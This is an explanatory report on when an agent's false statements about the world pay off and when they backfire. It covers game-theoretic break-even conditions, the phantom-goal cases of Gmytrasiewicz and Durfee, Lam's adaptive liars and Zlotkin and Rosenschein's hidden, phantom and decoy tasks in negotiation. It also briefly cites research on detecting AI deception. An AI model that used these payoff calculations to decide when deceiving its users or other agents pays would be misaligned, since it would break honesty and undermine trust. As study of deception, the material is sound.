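# When lying about the environment pays for a communicating agent, and when it backfires

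## What it means to lie about the environment, and what decides whether it pays

An agent lies about the environment when it gives another agent a description of the world that it believes to be false. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions and does better or worse depending on its choice, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. A forager that has found food can tell a rival that there is none. A delivery robot can report a nonexistent parcel on the far side of town so that another robot goes there and leaves the nearer work alone. Philosophers have long argued over what counts as a lie, and economists over when anyone should believe one. Biologists and computer scientists have encountered much the same problem in animal signals and software.

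The sender is the agent that transmits the message, and the hearer is the agent that receives it and then acts. A sender usually lies to get the hearer to act in a certain way. But a hearer that disbelieves the message may carry on as before, or may do what the sender hoped to prevent, in which case the sender would have done better to send nothing.

### Lies, mistakes and silence

No definition of lying is generally accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The traditional definition requires that the liar make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false, as a story by Jean-Paul Sartre illustrates. A prisoner under interrogation in the Spanish Civil War tells his captors that his comrade is in a cemetery, though he is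 sure the comrade is hiding somewhere else. The captors find the comrade there and arrest him. The prisoner lied, though what he said was true. His captors went where he wanted them to go, but the lie backfired because he was wrong about where his comrade was.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses a simpler definition. Messages have accepted meanings of the form "the state of the world is one of these", and a message is a lie if the state, as the sender knows it, is not among those named. The definition doesn't depend on what the sender hopes for or how the hearer reacts. It suits this report better than the traditional definition, which requires the speaker to believe the addressee is a person and so rules out lying to a dog or a robot. In this report, a lie is a statement that its sender believes to be false, and an environment message is a statement about the state of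 the world, whether true or false.

If the forager overlooks the far corner of a field and reports the field empty, it has made an honest mistake rather than lied, because it said what it believed, even if the rival loses a meal as a result. Silence can be a lie only if the parties have agreed beforehand that it stands for a statement. For example, a Californian court convicted a prospective juror of perjury because he had not raised his hand when questioned. If the forager knows exactly where the food is but reports only that "there is food somewhere in the valley", its report is, in Sobel's terms, true but not the whole truth.

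Lying also differs from deceiving. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviewed attempts to formalise both ideas in logic and found that they differ mainly in whether they require success. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but deception requires that the victim end up with the false belief. Under Sobel's test, a message deceives if the sender had another message available that would have left the hearer's beliefs closer to the truth. By this test, a hearer that ignores all messages cannot be deceived, however many lies it hears. Nor does a lie have to deceive a hearer that pays attention to it. If every seller inflates the quality of the goods and every buyer marks the claim down by the right amount, the sellers lie and the buyers end up with accurate beliefs.

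### Why a false promise can still come true

An intention message states what the sender is going to do. It can be false too, as when a partner in a joint project promises to work hard while planning to slack. Unlike the sender of an environment message, the partner can still make the statement true. If the forager calls a full field empty and then strips it before the rival arrives, the statement is still false, because the field was full when the forager spoke.

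Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe the same difference from the hearer's side. A hearer weighing a claim about the world should ask whether the sender would want it believed if it were true, and whether the sender would want it believed if it were false. If the claim is about the sender's plans, the hearer should also ask whether the sender would have a reason to carry them out once she thought the hearer believed her. Suppose Susan wants to dine with a friend and tells the friend that she is going to a certain restaurant. Once she thinks the friend believes her, she expects to find the friend there, so she goes. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. A description of the world cannot be self-committing in this way, since a full field stays full whether or not the rival believes it is.

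In *Lying About What You Know or About What You Do?*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2013) tested whether the distinction between lying about the environment and lying about one's own actions affects how people behave. Two players each decided whether to pay into a common project. The return on a contribution was low, intermediate or high with equal chances, and only one player knew which. At the intermediate return, the pair did best if both paid in, but each did better individually by holding back. The informed player therefore had a motive to lie to get the other to contribute, and then contribute nothing. Some informed players could talk only about the return, and others only about their own contribution. Serra-Garcia and colleagues predicted from theory that this difference would not matter.

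The topic of the message made a large difference. At the intermediate return, informed players were truthful 20.6% of the time when they talked about the return and 41.1% when they talked about their contribution. In a follow-up, players sent the message only after they had chosen, so "I contribute" became "I have contributed". The share who held back rose from 67% under the original wording to 83%, close to the 86% among players who talked about the return. A report on one's own past action describes a settled fact, as a report on the state of the field does, and players treated it that way. So how often people break promises is a poor guide to how readily they will misdescribe the world.

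### The vocabulary of games

In decision theory and game theory, a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs, 2014) defines an action's expected utility, or expected payoff, as the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other agents do.

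An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone and every agent's beliefs match what the others do. Farrell and Rabin warn that an equilibrium only satisfies certain technical conditions, and some equilibria are not believable as forecasts of behaviour.

A hearer can use Bayes's rule to revise its beliefs when it receives a message. It multiplies the probability it gave each possible state before the message by the chance that the sender would have sent that message in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one.

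Cheap talk consists of messages that bind nobody, cannot be checked and do not in themselves change the sender's payoff. The hearer's response can still leave the sender worse off. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, an applicant of low ability gets a payoff of 1 in an easy job and 0 in a demanding one she cannot handle. If she claims to be highly able and the employer believes her, she ends up in the demanding job and gets 0 instead of 1. When the sender's and hearer's motives conflict enough, a sensible hearer ignores cheap talk altogether.

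### The break-even probability

The value of a message is the sender's expected payoff from its best action after sending the message, minus its expected payoff from its best action without sending it. The definition uses the best action in each case because a sender can often adapt its plans to what it has just said. If the value is negative, the sender can expect to do better by not sending the message.

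For a lie aimed at a single action by the hearer, three payoffs settle the matter. Let S be the sender's payoff if the hearer acts as hoped, F the payoff if it does not, and N the expected payoff if the sender says nothing. Let q be the chance, as the sender sees it, that the hearer acts as hoped after hearing the lie. The lie pays when

q × S + (1 − q) × F > N.

If success is better than failure, this rearranges to

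q > (N − F) / (S − F).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Its numerator is how much worse a failed lie is for the sender than silence, and its denominator is how much better a successful lie is than a failed one. If failure is no worse than silence, a lie with any chance of success is worth telling. If success is no better than silence and failure is worse, the lie is not worth telling, however persuasive it is.

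Suppose a forager in a good field tells an approaching rival that the field is empty. The forager gets 8 if the rival goes elsewhere and 3 if the rival comes in anyway. If the forager says nothing, it gets 4 on average. Let q be the probability that the rival goes elsewhere after hearing the lie. Lying is better than saying nothing when 8q + 3(1 − q) exceeds 4, which happens when q exceeds 0.2. If q is 0.5, the forager averages 5.5 by lying, which is 1.5 more than it gets by saying nothing. If q is 0.1, it averages 3.5, which is 0.5 less.

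If the forager's payoff depends only on whether the rival comes in, the threshold is as low as 0.2 because a rival who hears nothing stays away only one time in five. That is the chance that gives silence its expected payoff of 4 (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4). The lie therefore benefits the forager if it raises this chance at all, and backfires if it lowers it, as when the rival reasons that nobody bothers to advertise an empty field. If lying has drawbacks of its own, such as time spent talking or a rival who comes in angry, the threshold is higher than the chance that the rival stays away under silence.

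A penalty for detection has this effect. Suppose that a rival who comes in, and so finds the food, makes the forager lose a further c. The payoff from failure falls to 3 − c and the threshold becomes (1 + c) / (5 + c). A penalty of 1 raises it from 0.2 to about 0.33, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 0.5. However large the penalty, a forager sure enough of success would still lie. If the truth always comes out later, even a successful liar is penalized, so c comes off both payoffs and the threshold becomes (1 + c) / 5, which is 0.4 for a penalty of 1 and 0.8 for a penalty of 3. With a penalty of 4 or more, no lie is worth telling. Economists build a penalty of this sort into disclosure games, where, as Sobel describes them, false claims are penalized so heavily that the sender can withhold information but never makes a false claim.

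The condition compares lying only with staying silent. If the sender can also tell the truth, and doing so would benefit it more than silence, then lying is worthwhile only if it benefits the sender more than the truth would.

### Belief and action

The variable q is the chance that the hearer acts as the sender wants, which can be higher or lower than the chance that the hearer believes the lie.

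A message can deceive the hearer without changing what it does. A rival told that a field is empty may believe it and still walk through the field to reach the river. Sobel describes an equilibrium of this kind, in which a message leaves the hearer with less accurate beliefs than it might have had, but the hearer would have chosen the same action anyway.

The opposite case, in which a lie changes what the listener does even though the listener doesn't much believe it, is probably more important. Suppose a rival puts the chance of food in a field at 0.6 and will enter if that chance is above 0.5. It knows that foragers in empty fields always say "empty", and that half of those in full fields say so too. By Bayes's rule, the chance of food after it hears "empty" is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43. The rival therefore stays away, even though it thinks there is a 43% chance that the forager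 is lying. If every forager in a full field said "empty", the message would leave the chance at 0.6 and the rival would enter. With these numbers, the lie stops working once more than two-thirds of the foragers in full fields tell it.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a small game built on the same principle. One agent sees which of three equally likely numbers has come up and signals a number to another agent, which then bets on one. In 90% of rounds, the signaller does best if the bet is right. In the other 10%, it does better if the bet falls on the next number along, so it signals that number. The bettor cannot tell which kind of round it is in, but it still does best to follow the signal every time, because that wins 90% of its bets and guessing would win a third.

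Sahbane and colleagues say an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. By that definition, the rival that stays away at 0.43 believes the field is empty. The definition is practical for software that can't be asked what it believes, and the sender's immediate payoff depends only on how the hearer acts. But it doesn't distinguish a hearer that is convinced from one that is only acting on the probabilities, and only the convinced hearer will keep acting the same way if those probabilities shift a little.

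The experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues shows roughly how large the effect is among people. Without messages, 39% of uninformed players contributed, compared with 61% of those who were told that the return was high. The message persuaded a fair number of players even though they had good reason to doubt it. In another version of the game, players could see that the informed player had contributed, and 88% of them did the same.

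### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A calculation like the forager's takes the hearer's level of trust, q, as given. It can show that a lie would benefit the sender at some value of q, but not whether a hearer would ever trust that much. Equilibrium theory derives the hearer's response from what the hearer knows about the sender's motives. It assumes that both sides reason well, and it often allows more than one equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin point out that every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the hearer ignores all messages, even where both parties would gain if the hearer listened.

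Experiments with people measure q directly. They are also the best check on theory, and they have repeatedly contradicted it, since people lie less, and question each other less, than self-interest would suggest. Their weakness is that the experimenter chooses the payoffs and the permitted messages, and the wording alone can double the rate of honesty. Studies of animals, robots and trained agents show which misleading signals survive when selection or training rewards success, but what the sender believes usually has to be inferred, and "lie" fits some of these cases only loosely. With language models, researchers can run the same exchange hundreds of times and change one sentence of the instructions between runs. The results describe how a particular model behaves under particular instructions, and either may be out of date within months.

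## Worked cases: a phantom goal that pays and one that does not

The forager's calculation took the rival's trust as given, but *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust Among Communicating Autonomous Agents* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 1993) tries to derive a hearer's trust from the motives of both sides. It works through three messages between two agents, R1 and R2. In the first case, R1 tells the truth about a goal behind a wall, and R2 believes it. In the second, R1 invents a goal and benefits whether or not R2 believes the lie. In the third, R1 tells the same kind of lie when less is at stake and gains nothing.

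An invented goal like this is called a phantom, a word Zlotkin and Rosenschein also use for the imaginary letters in their negotiation problems.

### Models of models

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee call their approach the recursive modelling method. R1 starts with a payoff matrix, a table that gives its payoff for every combination of its own action and R2's. To use the table, R1 has to predict what R2 will do, so it builds a second matrix with R2's payoffs as R1 understands them. But R2's choice depends on what R2 expects R1 to do. R1 therefore needs a model of R2's model of R1, then a model of R2's model of R1's model of R2, and so on, in principle without end.

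Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, argue that a real agent's information runs out after a few levels. Where R1 knows nothing about how R2 models it, the method gives each possible action the same probability. R1 uses these probabilities to find the best action one level up, then uses that result at the next level, until it can predict what R2 will do and choose its own action.

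A message matters if it changes something in this stack. To value a message, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee solve the stack with and without the message and compare R1's best payoff in each case. Telling a fellow robot the temperature of a distant star has zero value, because nothing either robot might do depends on it.

A message can also have negative value, even when it is true and the agents are on the same side. In one of their examples, R1 can acknowledge a report from R2 over an unreliable channel. If R2 doubts that its report got through and the acknowledgment has less than an even chance of arriving, R1 does better not to send it, because R1 could then no longer predict R2's behavior well enough to plan around it.

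### A true message about a hidden goal

In the first of the 1993 cases, R1 tells R2 about a real goal behind a wall. The message is worth 2 to R1. R2 believes it because R1 would gain nothing by making the goal up. The message therefore passes one of Farrell and Rabin's tests for a claim about the world.

The 2001 article works through the full calculation for a closely related case, with trees in place of the wall. Two robots are gathering information. An observation from point P1 is worth 2 and one from point P2 is worth 4. Each robot's payoff is the total value that the pair collects minus its own travel cost. R1's travel cost is 1 to P1 and 2 to P2, while R2's is 2 to P1 and 1 to P2. Trees stand between R2 and P2, so R1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that R2 knows about P2.

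R1 first works out what R2 would do if it did not know about P2. Going to P1 would earn R2 nothing, since the observation is worth 2 and the trip costs 2. Staying still would earn it 2 if R1 went to P1 and nothing otherwise, an average of 1 if R2 considers both equally likely. So R2 would stay still. If R2 did know about P2, it would go there, for an average payoff of 11/3. R1 therefore expects R2 to stay still with probability 0.9 and to go to P2 with probability 0.1. R1's best reply is to go to P2 itself, for a payoff of 2.

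If R1 says there is a second point behind the trees, R2 will go to P2. R1 can then take P1 and collect 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. The message is worth 5 − 2 = 3.

Suppose now that P2 does not exist and R1 claims that it does. R2, which would otherwise stay still, walks behind the trees and finds nothing. R1 goes to P1 for a payoff of 1, as it would have without the lie. R1 gains nothing by sending R2 away, because R2 can help it only by visiting P1. A hearer that can work this out has good reason to believe the message.

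Even a true message is worth sending only if it is likely enough to get through. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee give the message about P2 a probability p of getting through and find that it is worth 3.6p − 0.6 if p is above 1/6, and nothing otherwise. They had bad channels and unknown languages in mind, but the same formula holds if p is the chance that R2 believes the message, provided that a doubting R2 acts as if it had heard nothing. An honest R1 then gains 1.2 from the message if R2 believes it half the time, compared with 3 if R2 always believes it.

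### A phantom goal that pays

The second case has one real goal, G1, which is worth 10 to each agent no matter which of them achieves it. Achieving G1 would have a cost of 6 for R1 and 7 for R2. Each agent can either achieve G1 or stay still, and each would prefer that the other achieve it.

R1's payoffs are:

| | R2 does G1 | R2 stays still |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 does G1** | 4 | 4 |
| **R1 stays still** | 10 | 0 |

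R2's payoffs are:

| | R1 does G1 | R1 stays still |
|---|---|---|
| **R2 does G1** | 3 | 3 |
| **R2 stays still** | 10 | 0 |

Without a message, the recursion does not settle. Each agent should stay still if it expects the other to do G1, and do G1 if it expects the other to stay still. Each further level of reasoning therefore reverses the answer, and the forecast depends on where the reasoning stops. The method treats the unresolved alternatives as equally likely. R1 then compares a certain 4 from doing G1 with an average of 5 from staying still, while R2 compares 3 with 5. Both stay still and get nothing instead of the 5 they expected.

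Now R1 tells R2 that it has found another goal, worth 15, which does not actually exist. If R2 believes this, it expects R1 to pursue the phantom goal, leaving nobody to do G1. Doing G1 would add 10 to R2's payoff at a cost of 7, so R2 does it.

Suppose instead that R2 is sure the phantom does not exist. It still has to predict what R1 will do. If R1 expects the story to work, it will stay still and wait for its 10. If R1 has no idea whether the story will work and treats R2's two actions as equally likely, it will also stay still, because that gives it an expected 5, compared with 4 for doing G1 itself. R2 can therefore expect R1 to leave G1 undone, so it does G1 for 3 rather than stay still for nothing. R1 would do G1 itself only if it thought the story was likely to fail, and then it would have had little reason to tell the story.

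So R2 pursues G1 whether or not it believes the lie, and R1's expected payoff rises from 5 to 10. The deceived agent, R2, also gains. It gets 3, whereas without the message both agents would stay still and it would get nothing. R2 would have preferred R1 to do the work, but the method's assumptions ruled that out.

### The same lie with less at stake

In the third case, G1 is worth only 3 and would cost R1 1 to achieve. R1 can gain 2 by achieving G1 itself, or 3 if R2 does it. R1 considers telling R2 about a phantom goal worth 4.

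If R2 believed the lie, it would again expect R1 to go after the phantom and would do G1 itself, as long as its own cost was below 3. If R2 didn't believe it, an R1 that gave R2's two actions equal chances would now average 1.5 by staying still, against 2 for doing the job. R2 can expect such an R1 to do the job, so it can wait, and the lie's success now depends on whether R2 believes it.

R2 might start by assuming that it will believe the message. Lying would then raise R1's payoff from 2 to 3, so R1 has a motive to invent the goal, and R2 should not believe it. But if R2 won't believe the message, R1 gains nothing by lying. If R1 knows this, it has no reason to invent the goal, so perhaps the goal is real and R2 should believe the message. That restores the motive to lie. The answer alternates between "believed" and "not believed" from one level to the next, just as it did between "does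 G1" and "stays still" in the case without a message.

Again the method gives the two possibilities equal weight. If R1 lies and then relies on R2, it gets 3 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 1.5. It does better to do G1 itself and get 2, the same as it would have got by saying nothing, so the lie has zero value. The lie does no harm if R1 then does G1 itself, but if R1 relies on R2, it averages 0.5 less than if it had said nothing.

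### A threshold for shared jobs

The difference between the second and third cases comes down to one ratio. The calculation that follows is this report's own. Let v be the worth of the job to the sender and c the sender's cost of doing it. If the hearer does the job the sender gets v, if nobody does it the sender gets 0, and if the sender does it the payoff is v − c. In the notation of the general rule, S = v, F = 0 and N = v − c. The break-even probability is therefore

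(N − F) / (S − F) = (v − c) / v = 1 − c/v.

For the job worth 10 that costs R1 6, the threshold is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. For the job worth 3 that costs R1 1, it is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The threshold is lower when the cost is a larger share of the job's worth, because the sender gives up less by gambling on someone else. When the cost is a small share, the job is hardly worth lying about, since the sender can get most of its value without lying.

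The formula assumes that N is what the sender gets by doing the job itself. That is true in the third case but not in the second, where the method already assigns 5 to R1's silence because R2 might do the job anyway. The lie is therefore worth telling only if it raises R2's chance of doing G1 above 0.5. With R2 certain to do G1, this makes no difference.

The formula also assumes that R1 must commit before it sees what R2 does. If R1 could lie, watch, and then do the job itself if R2 stayed put, a failed lie would leave it with v − c, the same as silence. The threshold would fall to zero, and R1 might as well lie. A real robot with time to wait may often be in that position, unless the delay itself reduces its payoff.

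### How much depends on the equal chances

Equal weighting puts the probability that R2 does G1 at 0.5. The two lies have different results only because 0.5 falls between 0.4 and 2/3. If R1 started from 0.3, it would do the job itself in both cases, and a disbelieving R2 could safely wait for it. If R1 started from 0.7, it would stay still in both cases, and even a disbelieving R2 would have to do the work. Under the equal-chances rule, such a lie works on a disbeliever exactly when the job costs the liar more than half of what it is worth.

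Equal chances are a reasonable way to represent ignorance, and in the example with the trees R2 knows nothing about R1. In the second case both agents know both tables, but their reasoning still fails to settle, and it is much less clear why equal chances should represent that failure.

The forecast also contradicts itself. R1 gives R2 an even chance of doing G1, but under the method R2, which reasons in the same way, is certain to stay still. If R2 reasoned one step further, it would see that R1 was going to stay still, and it would do G1 for 3 without hearing any lie. R1 would then get its 10 without doing anything. The disbelieving R2 does take this further step after the message. So part of the lie's apparent value comes from letting R2 think further ahead after the message than before it.

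No equilibrium contains such a mismatch. Without any message, the second case has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent does G1 while the other stays still. In the third, a mixed equilibrium, each agent chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other indifferent between doing G1 and staying still. R2 does G1 with probability 0.4, so staying still is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to R1, the same as doing G1. R1 does G1 with probability 0.3, so staying still is worth 3 to R2. Both agents do G1 12% of the time, and neither does it 42% of the time.

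With the lie, R1 gets 10 and R2 gets 3. What each of them gains by it depends on what would have happened otherwise:

| Without the message | R1 gets | R2 gets | R1's gain from the lie | R2's gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay still, as the method predicts | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 would have done G1 | 4 | 10 | 6 | −7 |
| R2 would have done G1 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

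The first row shows what the agents receive, although R1 expected 5 and would itself put the gain at 5. Only in that row does the lie benefit R2, its victim. In the mixed equilibrium R2 neither gains nor loses, and if R1 would otherwise have done the work, the lie leaves R2 worse off by 7. R1 gains in every row except the one in which R2 was going to do the job anyway.

### Whether the truth would have done as well

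R1 wants R2 to believe that R1 will not do G1. R1 uses the phantom goal to convey this indirectly, but it could instead sincerely announce, "I will not do G1."

This would be a self-committing intention message, because if R1 thinks R2 believes the message, R1 prefers to stay still and get 10 rather than 4. If R2 believes the announcement, it does G1 to get 3 rather than nothing. R1 then gets as much as the lie would have given it, without saying anything false. The announcement would also work in the third case if R2 believed it, and R1 would get 3, whereas the lie got it no more than silence did.

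Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's 2001 article compares messages about the sender's plans with messages about the environment, though only for honest senders. In the example with the trees, telling R2 "I will observe from P2" is worth 1 to R1, while telling R2 that P2 exists is worth 3. In another example, R1 wears camouflage, and R2 has an even chance of mistaking it for a bush. There, "I will observe from P1" is worth 2 and "I am not a bush" is worth 0.5. A statement of plans works better when the hearer already knows the terrain but is unsure what the speaker will do, as R2 is in the second example, where both agents know all about G1.

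The phantom does have one advantage over a plain refusal, which is that it gives R2 a reason to believe R1 won't do G1. R2 may doubt a plain refusal and wait for R1 to give in, because an R1 that saw R2 standing idle would rather do the job for 4 than get nothing. But if R2 believes in a goal worth 15, and that goal would cost R1 less than 11 to reach, R2 thinks R1 has something better to do than G1, so waiting looks pointless.

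That advantage disappears when R2 doesn't believe in the phantom goal. R2 then learns only that R1 is trying to avoid the work, which is roughly what it would have learned from the honest refusal. So the false description contributes little to the most striking result in the 1993 article, a lie that succeeds without being believed. The description works as a statement of intent, which R1 could have made truthfully.

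### What Lam changed

Lam (2004) objects to the equal chances and replaces them in *Honesty, Trust, and Rational Communication in Multiagent Semi-Competitive Environments*, a master's thesis from Hong Kong. Lam observes that when an agent runs out of information, the matrices at the bottom of its stack start to repeat those higher up. The agent can therefore link the levels in a loop, feed each level's best action into the next, and repeat this until the answers stop changing.

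Lam's example has three agents and three goals. Every agent that tries for a goal incurs its cost, but only one can collect its worth, according to a fixed order of priority. R1 comes last in every order. With equal chances at the bottom, R1 predicts that R2 will go for G1 and R3 for G3. R1 would lose to them at both goals, and G2's cost to R1 exceeds its worth, so R1 stays still and gets 0.

With the loop, R1 reasons further about R3. Because G3 is the richest goal and R2 has priority there, R3 will expect R2 to take it and will settle for G2. But R1 knows, and R3 does not, that R2 has never heard of G3 and will go for G1. That leaves G3 free, so R1 goes there and gets 20 − 15 = 5.

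Lam's procedure improves on assuming equal chances when its loop settles on one answer, but in the second of the 1993 cases it can settle on either of two. If R1 starts by guessing that R2 will do G1, it concludes that it should stay still, which confirms the guess. If it starts by guessing that R2 will stay still, it concludes that it should do the job, which also confirms the guess. Under the first answer, R1 gets 10 without sending a message, so a lie gains it nothing. Under the second, it gets 4, so a successful lie gains it 6. In a game like this one, the procedure no longer assumes equal chances, but its result depends on the opening guess. In a game where each agent's best reply keeps changing in response to the other's, the loop would never settle.

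The thesis also contains a phantom goal that harms the agent that believes in it. R3 wants G3 for itself but would lose it to R2, so it tells R2 about a fourth goal, worth 24, that R2 can reach at a cost of 4. If R2 believes this and goes, it finds nothing and ends up with −4, whereas G1 would have given it 6. In the 1993 cases, by contrast, R2 wanted G1 done and got some benefit from doing it.

Meanwhile, R1 has told R2 the truth about G3, which would give R2 a payoff of 18 if R2 believed it. R2 can follow only one of the two messages. If it thinks each has an even chance of being true, both have an expected payoff of 8, and it cannot tell the honest message from the lie. Following R1 has a higher expected payoff than taking the safe 6 if the probability that R1 is truthful is above 0.4. For R3, the threshold is about 0.42.

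A liar can lower that second figure by promising more. Lam imagines a sender that reports a goal worth 1,000 at a cost of only 10. A hearer with a guaranteed payoff of 6 should pursue the goal if the chance that it exists is above 1.6%. Lam's main objection to the 1993 theory is that agents which weigh only expected payoffs are easy to cheat with such extravagant claims. This is partly unfair, because the hearer in the wall case asks whether the sender had a motive to lie, and in the second case R2 never wants the phantom for itself, so it hardly matters how large R1 says it is. But the 1993 hearer has no memory, so a past lie does not make it trust the sender less. Gmytrasiewicz's later planning models also address this gap.

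Lam's remedy is to have each side keep a record of the other. A sender calculates its temptation to lie from the expected gain, how easily this hearer has been fooled before, and its own willingness to take risks. It lies only if the temptation exceeds a threshold called its sincerity. A hearer similarly compares a message's persuasiveness with its own threshold, called stubbornness. In the adaptive version, a hearer becomes more stubborn after being cheated, and a sender becomes more sincere after losing the hearer's trust.

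Lam ran 1,000 simulated games of 5,000 rounds each. Against hearers that chose the message promising the most, a sender that always lied gained 980 on average, about the same as the adaptive sender's 976. Against adaptive hearers, the sender that always lied lost 2,387, while the adaptive sender gained 1,620, largely because it had learned to be honest with them.

The simulation's rules explain some of that gap. A sender gained whenever a hearer believed its message and lost whenever a hearer did not. In the third of the 1993 cases, by contrast, a disbelieved lie left R1 no worse off than silence, as long as R1 then did the job itself.

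## Lies in negotiation: hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

The adaptive senders in Lam's simulation became honest because hearers stopped trusting them. Designers can also try to remove the reason for lying before the agents meet, by choosing the rules under which they bargain. Two computer scientists, Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein, studied when this is possible in papers from the late 1980s and 1990s and in a 1994 book, *Rules of Encounter*. Their agents declare the jobs they have to do, and a fixed protocol then divides up the declared jobs. An agent lies by making a false declaration.

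### Two postmen and a protocol

*Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) describes two postmen, A and B. Each must deliver a set of letters to various mailboxes and then return to the post office. Only walking takes effort. A postman can carry any number of letters, and the two can exchange letters before they set out, so if both have a letter for the same street, one of them can save the trip.

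An agent's gain from a deal is the distance it would have walked alone minus the distance it walks under the deal. If the talks fail, each agent delivers its own letters and gains nothing, so neither will accept a deal with an expected gain below zero.

The agents can make three kinds of deal:

- A pure deal assigns every letter to one agent or the other.
- A mixed deal splits the letters into two bundles and holds a weighted lottery to decide who takes which.
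- An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one bundle contains all the letters.

Both agents make offers at the same time, and the talks fail if neither concedes. Each agent divides what it would lose by accepting the other's offer by what it would lose if the talks failed, and the agent with the smaller ratio concedes. They settle on the deal with the largest product of their gains, and if two deals tie, they may have to toss a coin. With mixed deals, both agents gain the same amount.

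An agent may not know which letters the other has, so both declare their letters before bargaining. They then bargain as if both declarations were true.

### A hidden letter

In the 1989 example, eight points, including the post office, are spaced 1 apart on a ring road. B has a letter for the point directly opposite the post office, 4 away. A has one letter for the point next to the post office and another for the point 3 away in the other direction. Either agent would walk 8 alone. One trip around the ring can deliver all three letters, so honest agents toss a coin to decide who makes it, and each gains 4 on average.

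Suppose A hides the letter for the nearby point and the agents can make only pure deals. A then appears to need to walk only 6, so it can't be expected to accept a trip around the whole ring. B has to make that trip anyway and passes A's declared address on the way, so B takes both letters and gains nothing. A delivers the hidden letter itself, walks 2, and gains 6 instead of 4. Together the agents walk 10, whereas honest agents would have walked 8.

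This lie is safe because B never finds out about the hidden letter. But A can't tell whether the lie will help unless it knows where B is going. Suppose B's only letter were for the same nearby point. Honest agents would toss a coin to decide who went there, so A would walk 7 on average. If A hid its letter, the agents would see nothing to share, and A would walk its full 8.

In the original example, mixed deals also turn the lie into a loss. A appears to need a walk of 6 and B a walk of 8, so equal gains require A to take the whole job with probability 3/8. If A gets the job, it walks 8 and drops off the hidden letter on the way. If B gets it, A still has to walk 2 to deliver that letter. A's expected walk is

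(3/8) × 8 + (5/8) × 2 = 4.25,

so it gains 3.75, compared with 4 for honesty. B gains 3 instead of 4. The lie backfires on A even though B believes it.

### A phantom letter

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, give an example in which one road from the post office leads to a mailbox 1 unit away and another leads to a mailbox 2 units away. Both agents have letters for both mailboxes, so either would walk 6 units alone, including the return trips. Under a pure deal, honest agents take one road each and toss a coin for the shorter one. The agent on the shorter road gains 4 and the other gains 2, an average of 3.

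A now claims to have another letter, for an address 3 beyond the nearer mailbox. B won't take that road, because the round trip of 8 is longer than the 6 it would walk alone, so the agents agree that A will take that road and B the other. A walks to the nearer mailbox, turns back, and gains 4. B gains 2 and cannot check whether A delivered the extra letter.

Mixed deals expose this lie. A's own round now appears to be 12, the same length as the whole job, so equal gains require A to do everything with probability 3/4. With probability 1/4, B gets the job and asks A for the letter, which A can't produce. Even without a penalty, A loses by lying, because it really walks 6 with probability 3/4, for an expected gain of 1.5, half what it would have gained by telling the truth.

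A decoy passes this check because the liar can produce the false task on demand. If B asks for the letter, A scribbles a note, addresses it, and hands it over. A decoy wouldn't help A on this map, because A would still have a 3/4 chance of doing the whole job, but it can help on a different map.

### A decoy that pays

The second map in the 1996 paper has a ring of seven points spaced 1 apart. One is the post office. A has letters for the first four points after the post office in one direction, and B has letters for the other two. A shortcut of length 2 runs from A's farthest mailbox back to the post office, with an eighth point halfway along it. Working alone, A would walk 6, returning by the shortcut, and B would walk 4. Delivering all the letters together takes one trip around the ring, a walk of 7.

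Under an all-or-nothing deal, honest agents give A the whole job with probability 9/14, and each gains 1.5. Now A claims to have a letter for the point on the shortcut. This adds nothing to A's own round, which passes that point anyway. But it appears to raise the length of the whole job from 7 to 9, because the agent that goes around the ring would have to make a detour. A's chance of getting the job falls to 11/18. If A does get it, it skips the detour and walks 7, so its gain is

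6 − (11/18) × 7 ≈ 1.72.

B's gain falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Seven times in eighteen, B does the whole job and makes a detour to deliver a worthless note.

If A couldn't produce the letter, B would catch the lie in those seven cases. The lie is worth 2/9 to A, so if B penalized A but the deal still stood, any penalty above 4/7 would make the lie unprofitable.

### Which lies can pay

The two maps differ in how task costs combine. Let c(X) be the lowest cost for one agent to do all the tasks in a set X. A domain is a kind of work with its own cost function, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein define three classes of domain.

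In a subadditive domain, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately: c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). The postmen's domain is subadditive because the postmen have to return to the post office. If they could finish at the last mailbox, visiting two addresses on opposite sides of the office, each 1 away, would mean walking a distance of 1 for each separately but 3 for both together.

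A domain is concave if extra tasks never add more work to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. That is, if X is part of Y, then c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X). Postal rounds are concave if the roads form a tree, with no loops. The ring with a shortcut is not concave, because the false letter adds nothing to A's own round but adds 2 to the whole job.

In a modular domain, combining two sets of tasks saves only the cost of the tasks they share: c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y). Sending faxes is modular if each destination has a fixed connection charge that covers any number of pages. Every modular domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive.

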